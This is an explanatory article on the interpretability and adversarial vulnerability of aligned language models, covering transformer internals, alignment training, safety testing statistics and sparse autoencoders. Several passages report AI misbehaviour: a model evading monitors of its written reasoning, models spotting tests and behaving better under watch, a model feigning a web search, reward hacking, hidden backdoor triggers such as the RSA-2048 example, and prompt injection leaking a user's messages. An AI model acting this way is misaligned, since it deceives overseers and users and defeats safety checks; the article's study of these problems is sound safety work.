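# Interpretability and adversarial vulnerability of aligned language models

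## What is an aligned language model, and what goes on inside it?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers first train a model to predict text. An aligned language model is one that its developer has then trained further to follow the developer's intentions, which include refusing harmful requests. Even after this training, nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its answers, and people who choose its inputs, training data or weights (the fixed numbers that determine how it computes) can still make it misbehave.

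Interpretability is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the computations inside the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, which is that researchers can use their understanding of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to change it on purpose. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) defines an adversarial attack as feeding a system carefully manipulated input so that it reliably produces wrong output to the attacker's advantage. The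 survey also counts poisoning the training data as an attack.

### From a prompt to the next word

A well-trained language model should complete the sentence "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The example comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete such sentences. Both are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

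The software first cuts the sentence into tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be a punctuation mark or part of a word. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) shows "cleverest" splitting into "cle", "ve" and "rest". The network then looks up each token in a table to get its vector, a long list of numbers. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, the table had 50,257 entries of 12,288 numbers each. Training set all of these numbers, more than 617 million in total.

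The network then passes the vectors, one per token, through a stack of layers. The version of GPT-2 that Geva and colleagues studied had 48 layers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93, according to Kimi's summary of its design. A standard layer has two parts.

Attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads run in parallel, each computing a "query" vector from the current token and a "key" vector from each of the current and earlier tokens. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's information the head copies to the current token. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate weights control which tokens a head copies from and what information it copies.

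The feed-forward block is made up of neurons and works on each token's vector alone. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the vector by its input weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to get its activation. It then contributes a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the input weights as pattern detectors, so a neuron adds more of its output when its pattern is present in the token's vector.

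Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it, so that the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate through it: each one reads from the stream and writes its result back. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

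$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$ and each $\Delta$ is the update from one part of the layer.

Geva and colleagues found that a model completes a sentence like "Beats Music is owned by" in three steps. In the early layers, the vector at "Music", the last token of the name, gathers information about the company. The vector at "by", the last token of the sentence, then takes in the relation, which is that the missing word is an owner. In the upper layers, attention copies the matching fact from the "Music" vector into the "by" vector.

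They established this mostly by disabling parts of the model. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens across a run of middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words, in somewhat earlier layers, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. To see what the subject's vector held, they converted it into its 50 top-scoring words and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share came close to half in the later layers. It dropped by about 88% when they zeroed ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks, and by less than 30% when they zeroed attention instead. The account still has gaps, because it rests on about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and in nearly a third of GPT-2's cases the final answer was not the top word for any attention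 layer.

At the end of the stack only the vector at "by" counts. The network multiplies it by one last matrix, which yields a score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the network has predicted well, "Apple" has the highest probability. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one, repeating the loop to produce longer answers. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) presents a tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser, where readers can type their own sentence and watch the probabilities change.

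The running sum is very useful for interpretability because it lets researchers examine which parts of the network raised an answer's score. Ferrando and colleagues show that, leaving aside some rescaling, the score for "Apple" is the sum of contributions from each attention head, each feed-forward block and the original token vector.

Some of the newest models no longer use the plain sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each part of a layer in Kimi K3 receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, a design its developers call Attention Residuals. The mixture is still a sum, but its weights change with the text, so a contribution no longer has a fixed weight. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that DeepSeek V4 instead widens the path that carries outputs between layers. The plain sum is still the right place to start, and most of the research in this field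 is based on it.

### Why the numbers are visible and their meaning is not

A model's weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same whatever the prompt. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion but uses only about 104 billion for any one token, because it sends each token through only a few of its many specialised feed-forward blocks. Activations are the numbers that the network computes anew for each text, such as the vector at "Music" after layer 20.

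Anyone who has a model's weights can run a prompt and save all of its activations exactly. Sharkey and colleagues note that nothing like this degree of access is possible with a biological brain. But the activations explain very little by themselves, because nobody wrote the program that produces them. Developers design the training process, and that process finds the weights. For example, researchers trained a small transformer on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and only later worked out that it used Fourier transforms, which people wouldn't normally use to add two numbers.

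There is also a mathematical reason. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour. The 500th number in the vector at "Music" therefore need not stand for anything. A direction, which is a particular combination of all the numbers, may carry meaning instead, but there are infinitely many directions. Individual neurons look more promising because each one applies a nonlinear function to its own value, so they can't be rotated in this way without changing the model's behaviour. But many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, so researchers have turned to other units of analysis.

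Geva and colleagues read their vectors by converting them into words, and they caution that this gives only an approximation, especially in early layers.

Current models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They generate this text token by token, as they do any other output, so it is evidence about the computation but not a transcript of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors that read this text, it sometimes succeeded.

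### How developers align a model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the developer penalises it by $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* estimates that a person reading non-stop would need more than 2,600 years to get through GPT-3's training text, and later models were trained on far more. The resulting model imitates text well, but it may respond to a question with either an answer or more questions, since both occur on web pages.

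Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People or other models write examples of instructions with good responses, and the developer continues training the model on those examples, using the same method as in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning then works from judgements instead of examples. In the version that uses human feedback, the model produces several answers to a prompt and people mark which they prefer. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Formally, training looks for weights $\theta$ that make

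$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

as large as possible: the average reward $r$ over answers $y$ that the model gives to prompts $x$, usually less a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers also have AI models do the judging, often against a written list of principles.

The model learns to refuse through the same two channels. The developer includes harmful requests among the training prompts and rewards the model for declining them. It also includes harmless requests that sound similar, so that the model does not decline everything. Training methods have grown more elaborate, and an October 2025 overview by OpenAI lists three newer ones: "safe completion", which rewards the most helpful answer that stays within safety limits; "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about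 written safety rules before it answers; and the "instruction hierarchy", which trains it to put the developer's instructions above the user's. OpenAI's alignment work on Astra began earlier in training, with the choice of pretraining data.

All of these stages score the model's outputs. Neither formula above has a term for the network's internals, so any internal mechanism that produces high-scoring outputs will do. Sharkey and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognised fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, because training rewarded correct answers and the fingers helped predict them. Refusals may have the same problem. A refusal is rewarded whether the network has learned something general about harm or merely reacts to certain wordings, and the difference shows only on requests unlike those in training, which are the ones attackers look for.

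### Who has access, and to what

How an attacker searches depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the weights and activations, so an attacker can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output and adjust the input accordingly, much as training adjusts the weights. With black-box access, an attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Shayegani and colleagues describe one option in this case, which is to build a stand-in model, attack it, and hope the attack also works on the target. Some attackers have intermediate access, such as the weights of a pretrained model but not those of the fine-tuned product. Outsiders normally have black-box access to models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra, while the developers have full access. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware has white-box access to it and can also retrain it.

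In a commercial chatbot, the model, with its trained refusals, is the innermost layer of a larger system. The next layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the company running the service places before the user's text. The network processes the system prompt as tokens like any others, and the prompt has only as much authority as training has given it.

Separate classifiers, which are other models or small add-ons that flag forbidden content, form another layer of protection. In the simplest arrangement, described in the safety documentation for one of OpenAI's image tools, a monitor checks inputs and outputs and blocks any that break the rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a less obvious kind, first added for GPT-5.6, that reads the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse.

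The outermost layer is account monitoring. OpenAI looks for abuse after conversations have taken place and applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk. At first, it also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. Because the model might overstep even without a malicious user, other monitors check its reasoning and actions and can halt a task.

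Two products that Anthropic released in June 2026 show how much these outer layers matter. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable, for general use, had safeguards that passed some queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these queries as certain requests in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (using a model's answers to train a copy). Mythos, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had some of those safeguards lifted. A test of Fable is thus a test of two models and the switch between them, which is why Moonshot labelled Fable's scores "with fallback" when it compared Kimi K3 with its rivals.

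Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can do so without a system prompt, classifiers or account checks. The download includes only the safeguards in the weights. Kimi (2026) warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and advises developers who need firm boundaries to write them into the system prompt, but anyone else running the model can leave that prompt out.

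## Why do alignment researchers treat opacity and attack as central problems?

During training, developers score a model's outputs only on the inputs they try, and attackers look for inputs the developers missed. If interpretability worked well enough, developers could check the model's behavior on those inputs without running them.

In *Large Language Model Alignment*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023) singled out both opacity and vulnerability to attack. They complained that earlier surveys dealt mainly with outer alignment, the choice of a training objective that matches what people want. Their own survey also covered inner alignment (whether the trained model reliably pursues that objective), mechanistic interpretability and attacks on aligned models.

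Alignment researchers saw three uses for interpretability. Developers could audit a model before release, looking for misaligned behaviour and its causes. They could make interpretability part of the reward, so that training favours models whose goals are visible. They could also monitor training to notice when a new ability or behaviour appears. In 2023 these were mostly hopes, since researchers were still working largely on simple tasks or toy models of one to four layers.

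Shen and colleagues described alignment as a safeguard that attackers can breach, whether by extracting private data, planting backdoors or crafting inputs. As evidence that the safeguard had some strength, they cited *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), in which Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found that the automated text attacks of the time mostly failed against an aligned chatbot. But Carlini and colleagues concluded that these failures were little evidence that the chatbot was robust, because the attacks also failed in cases where they knew a successful input existed.

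### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 prompts at random from the kind of use a model will get, and none of them produces a harmful answer. If the true failure rate is $p$, a clean result on $n$ prompts has probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

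The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, about 2.996, rounded up. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications. For 10,000 prompts with no failures, the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million uses. The real number may be far lower, but this test can't show it.

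Deployed models are also used far more than a million times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. To bring the bound down to one in a billion, a developer would need to test about 3 billion prompts without a failure.

Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, approaches the problem from the other end and asks how likely at least one failure is. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the outset, and the model then behaves acceptably $n$ times, the probability of at least one failure in the next $m$ uses is

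$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

With 10,000 clean tests and a million uses, that comes to 99%. Hubinger considers the starting assumption conservative, because there may be good reason to expect failures to be rare. Even so, the calculation is reassuring only when tests far outnumber uses, and a popular chatbot is used far more often than it is tested.

Developers can use a small test to forecast rare failures if they record how close each query came to causing one. Models choose their words partly at random, so a query that they nearly always refuse may occasionally work. If it works once in a thousand tries on average, somebody who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of working on a single try its elicitation probability, $p$. They convert it to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and find that the highest score rises roughly linearly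 with the logarithm of the number of queries. By fitting that line to the ten highest scores in a small test, they can estimate the elicitation probability of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. They tested this on older Claude models, with queries that all came from one fixed source and attackers who did not adapt.

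This arithmetic assumes that the test prompts resemble real use, and they often don't. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real users. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real traffic. A model that can tell the difference may behave better when it is being tested. To make tests more realistic, the researchers took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write the next reply. Only 5.12% of the resulting transcripts were labelled as tests.

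The resulting forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release, but some were far off. In one case, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and it did so 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures, since a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

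A failure rate is an average over some population of prompts, but an attacker chooses prompts deliberately and needs only one that works, which they can then send again or publish. Even superhuman average performance does not rule out such failures. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an experiment with KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97% of its games.

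Opacity and vulnerability to attack matter more when a single failure can do more harm. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes ones, where developers must avoid the worst case. A chatbot that occasionally swears is low-stakes. Carlini and colleagues note that some alignment researchers expect sufficiently advanced models to endanger humanity unless they are aligned. If those researchers are right, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once would be devastating.

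### When the training process finds the weakness

FAR.AI's researchers are less worried about attacks by people than about attacks that nobody intends, in which a model learns during training to exploit weak points in the models that developers use to supervise it.

The reward model, which stands in for human judges during reinforcement learning, is one of these. Like other networks, it misjudges some inputs. Its score can be written as

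$$r(x, y) = u(x, y) + e(x, y)$$

where $u$ is how good people would find answer $y$ to prompt $x$ if they judged it carefully, and $e$ is the reward model's error. Reinforcement learning raises the total and cannot tell the two parts apart. If answers with a large error are easier to reach than answers of high quality, training will tend to produce them. This is known as reward hacking. It requires no scheming on the model's part, because an ordinary optimisation algorithm is enough.

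FAR.AI extends the argument to any "helper", meaning a model that developers use to train or check their main system. It rates the risk of exploitation as high for reward models and for AI systems that help people judge answers they can't judge alone. Training on examples carries a lower risk, since the model gains little by deviating from them. It also rates the risk as relatively low for auditing tools, including interpretability tools, because developers do not normally use their verdicts to update the weights. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

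The protection for auditing tools is fragile, however. If a developer repeatedly abandons training runs that a tool flags and continues those it passes, the surviving model may be one that the tool misreads. A similar problem affects one of the uses that Shen and colleagues propose for interpretability, which is to make a measure of transparency part of the reward. Training then favors the easiest way to satisfy the measure, which makes the measure less trustworthy as an audit.

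Developers can limit the damage from training that exploits the reward model by penalising the language model for drifting from its original behaviour, or by collecting fresh human judgements as training proceeds. Researchers at FAR.AI doubt that people will always correct the reward model faster than training exploits it, and the language model may also learn to produce answers that mislead them. In 2023 they estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. They therefore favoured looking for alignment methods that still work when helper systems such as the reward model are exploitable.

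### Training against situations that nobody can construct

One response to attacks is adversarial training, in which an adversary (a person or another model) searches for inputs that make the model being trained behave unacceptably, and the developer penalises the model for each one. But the adversary has to produce these inputs, and some are practically impossible to produce.

Hubinger gives the example of RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody knew when he was writing. A model could behave well except when its input contains those primes. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour. The model would therefore pass every round of adversarial training and could misbehave years later, after somebody published the factors. The trigger could also be a date, since a model might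 behave differently once the text it reads mentions events later than its training data.

Relaxed adversarial training makes the adversary's task easier. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed the idea, and Hubinger worked it out in more detail. The adversary no longer has to supply an input. It supplies a description of one, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the described situation is to arise after release, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. The adversary looks for the description $\alpha$ that makes the product of these two probabilities as large as possible, and training uses the result as a penalty:

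$$\text{penalty} = \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\, \cdot\, P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha)$$

Weighting by likelihood solves a problem in Christiano's version. An unrestricted adversary could describe "inputs that make the model want to kill everyone", and no model could behave well on inputs defined that way. Christiano wanted to forbid such descriptions. In Hubinger's version they do little harm, because the overseer of a safe model should judge that such inputs hardly ever occur.

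The difficulty now falls on the overseer. Like the adversary, it can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048, so it has to predict the model's behaviour from what is inside the network. According to Hubinger, it might need to know what the model has learned about the world, which conditions its decisions depend on, how it would act in situations that nobody can set up, and, if the model is carrying out some kind of search, what it is searching for. This is why he calls transparency the core problem. In his scheme, the overseer starts out uncertain and approves a model only if it is confident that it would have noticed a fault, so it rejects an opaque model even if the model is harmless.

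The approach will only work if developers can find a model that is competitive, well behaved and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm its good behaviour. Hubinger thinks it has little chance without a method for finding such a model. The overseer is also a strengthened version of the model under training, for instance a person who can consult it, so a misaligned model could help to approve itself. Hubinger suggests using an earlier version of the model that the developer already trusts, provided that the current model can't learn to deceive that version between checks. Four years later, Shen and colleagues still described the approach as a proposal that needed experimental testing.

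### Should interpretability be a priority?

People who want safer models disagree about whether researchers should try to reverse-engineer them. The disagreement became prominent in April 2025, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for much more interpretability research.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei traces many of the risks of AI to opacity. He argues that watching a model's behaviour is an unreliable test for deception, because a deceptive model would behave well while people were watching. Opacity also makes it hard to show that the danger is real, which leaves people with theoretical arguments that some find convincing and others laughable. It makes misuse harder to prevent too, because developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically and find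 out what dangerous knowledge it has.

Amodei predicted that within five to ten years interpretability would become a dependable way to diagnose faults, which he compared to an MRI scan. Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Its researchers had found more than 30 million features (properties the network represents internally) in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he conceded that even a small model might contain a billion or more. The researchers had also planted a fault in a model and asked several teams to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

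Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) replied directly a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists do not forecast by tracking individual molecules. They doubt that anyone can reduce the terabytes of weights in an advanced model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

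Several interpretability results have held up poorly under further testing. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried another set of sentences. Google DeepMind spent months tracing a single ability in its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability research have been close to zero and that funders should scale it back.

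Their argument about size is a convincing reason to doubt that a whole model can be explained. It is a weaker objection to audits, because a developer who wants to know whether a model is lying does not need to know how it does everything else. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer. Relaxed adversarial training depends on predicting those cases, so an explanation that left them out would help the overseer little.

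Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. This still requires reading the model's activations, so the dispute is mostly about the level of detail at which researchers should work. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Hendrycks has helped develop representation engineering and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability.

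Supporters of the detailed approach accept some of the criticism. In *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that developers should design models for interpretability from the start, because training on outputs can leave deceptive reasoning in place. They concede that the main techniques for tracing a model's computations were not yet practical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

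Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved to a position in between. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, the team explained that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work on specific safety problems where it could measure progress. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, helped found the more ambitious programme. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda now thought its most ambitious vision was probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise tests, where adding a chosen direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

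The debate resumed in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are far easier to read than researchers had believed. Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

### Are jailbreaks only a security problem?

Another objection is that jailbreaks belong to computer security and reveal little about a model's aims. Someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon has got past a safeguard, but this does not mean the chatbot would do anything harmful if left alone. FAR.AI's researchers partly agree. They think a main system that is aligned but open to attack would not necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could repair its own weaknesses.

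Carlini and colleagues reply that attacks are useful even when no attacker is likely. Engineers might test a self-driving car under the worst conditions they can devise even if they don't expect anyone to try to make it crash. Similarly, a successful attack proves that a bad input exists, and ordinary accidents or unusual requests may lead to similar ones. This is a good reason to run the tests, but it doesn't make a jailbreak evidence that the model has bad aims. Developers can learn about misuse, but little else, from an input so contrived that nobody would ever write it by chance.

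Security and alignment are harder to separate when the user is honest. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, and the model may then send the user's private messages to a stranger. Whatever its aims, a model that does this is not doing what its developer or user intended.

Security and alignment become almost the same problem when the target is a reward model or a monitor. These systems evaluate another model's outputs, and training may already be pushing that model towards whatever they fail to catch. A jailbroken chatbot gives one user something it should have refused, but a monitor with the same kind of weakness could let a misaligned model go unnoticed.

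## Do the parts of a model have meanings that people can read?

To audit a model from the inside, a developer has to pick a part of it to read, and neurons are the obvious choice. If every neuron responded to one thing, such as dogs or legal language, the activations would read almost like a list of topics.

Many neurons turned out to respond to more than one kind of thing. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are a serious problem for an auditor. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* imagines a neuron that might be active because the text mentions a giraffe, or because the model has concluded that the user is an idiot whom it should undermine.

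In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation, the superposition hypothesis, that much of the field adopted. It holds that a network represents more properties, called features, than it has neurons, and that it represents each feature as a direction in its activation space, with the directions overlapping slightly. Any one neuron would then contribute to many directions, so it would respond to many features.

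### Three features in two numbers

The smallest example has three features and only two numbers to store them in. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, and spread the arrows evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The network stores the active features by adding up their arrows. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Each arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and -0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, with either of the others.

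If only feature 1 is active, the three readings are 1, -0.5 and -0.5. Many networks contain a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns these readings into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and -1, so after the ReLU the network recovers the right features at half their strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel out and all three readings are zero.

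Whether this is tolerable depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each one is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Two or more then coincide in about 3 texts out of 10,000. The alternative is to give two of the features a number each and drop the third, which loses something in 1 text out of 100. If $p$ is the share of texts in which each feature is active, and an error counts as the squared difference between the reading and the truth, the average errors are

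$$\text{overlapping: } \tfrac32\,p^2(1+p) \qquad\qquad \text{dropping one feature: } p$$

At 1%, overlapping gives an error 66 times smaller. It stays ahead until each feature is active in about 46% of texts.

Packing in more features can cause worse mistakes. Astral Codex Ten describes two neurons that hold five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the concepts are five arrows 72 degrees apart, with "apple" between "dog" and "heart", then "dog" and "heart" together would produce a reading of 0.62 for "apple" but only 0.19 each for "dog" and "heart".

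Large networks have room for many more features. Two random directions in 12,288 dimensions, the size of GPT-3's vectors, typically overlap by only about 0.009. But these overlaps add up, so a typical reading of one feature is off by about 0.09 when 100 others are active, and with 10,000 active the error is nearly as large as the signal. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition that the active features must be far fewer than the neurons, which are in turn far fewer than the total features.

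The paper also gives an example from older research on word vectors. The vector for "tie" is roughly a sum of several components, and the most important ones lie close to words for clothing and for competition records. According to the paper, there is ample evidence that trained networks use superposition.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can also arise without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes features at right angles to each other but tilted relative to the neurons. With two features and two neurons, a 45-degree tilt makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features do not overlap. People also find patterns easily. When researchers picked random directions in a network and looked at the texts that activated them most, they found coherent themes about as often as for neurons. Nobody has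 measured how much each of these causes contributes to polysemanticity in trained models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition in language models a hypothesis.

Most tests of superposition have used toy models in which the experimenters chose the features themselves. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead started from a language model with a feed-forward block of 8,192 neurons, only a limited number of which could be active at once, and trained an ordinary block of 1,024 neurons to reproduce its outputs. The smaller block's normalised squared error was 0.078, so an eighth as many neurons could closely reproduce the original block's outputs. This shows that such compression is possible with features that came from real text, but not that ordinary training produces it.

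### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them, and they have mostly used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

Researchers start by running the model on a great deal of text and saving its activations from one place, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Call one of these vectors $x$. The encoder turns it into a list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary:

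$$f = \text{ReLU}(W x + b)$$

The dictionary usually has many times more entries than $x$ has numbers, and the ReLU sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector. Each entry $i$ has a direction $d_i$, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to their strengths:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the directions, the encoder's weights $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the saved vectors:

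$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to set the penalty's importance. Without the penalty, a dictionary this large could reconstruct $x$ in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The directions also need a fixed length, normally 1, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

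The penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of every feature. For example, if a single feature is present with strength 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs $1 - \lambda/2$. Many newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the few highest strengths.

Suppose features 1 and 2 in the three-arrow example often occur together. Their sum is also an arrow of length 1. Describing it with the two original entries takes a total strength of 2, but a fourth entry pointing along the sum would need only 1. Training therefore favours adding an entry for the pair, even though the network has no separate feature for it. A dictionary can thus reach a low loss by describing the activations compactly, without quite matching the network's own features.

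After training, the entries have numbers but no names. To label an entry, researchers collect the passages in which it is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Two OpenAI models independently labelled the same entry from GPT-2 Small on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers publish such entries. One wrote 'occurrences of the number "500."' and the other "references to the number 500". Researchers can score a label by having another model predict, from the label alone, where the entry will be active in a new text.

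A good score shows that the label matches the feature's activity. To find out whether the feature also affects what the model does, researchers change its strength while the model is running:

$$x' = x + (f_i^{\text{new}} - f_i)\, d_i$$

Researchers can test an entry's label by changing the entry while keeping everything else in $x$ the same. If the label "French text" is accurate, increasing the entry during an English sentence should push the model towards French, and setting it to zero during a French sentence should make French less likely. If neither change has any effect, the entry may track French without the model using it, or other entries may serve the same function.

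A successful test of this kind supports the label but is not evidence for superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the same result would occur if the features were non-overlapping directions.

### From one layer to production models

The method became popular after Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied it to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons, including features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person rated samples of neurons and features on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not guess what it represented.

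A one-layer model is far simpler than a chatbot, and nobody knew whether the method would scale. In 2024, OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4, and Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, as Amodei mentions in his essay. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic increased its activation, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

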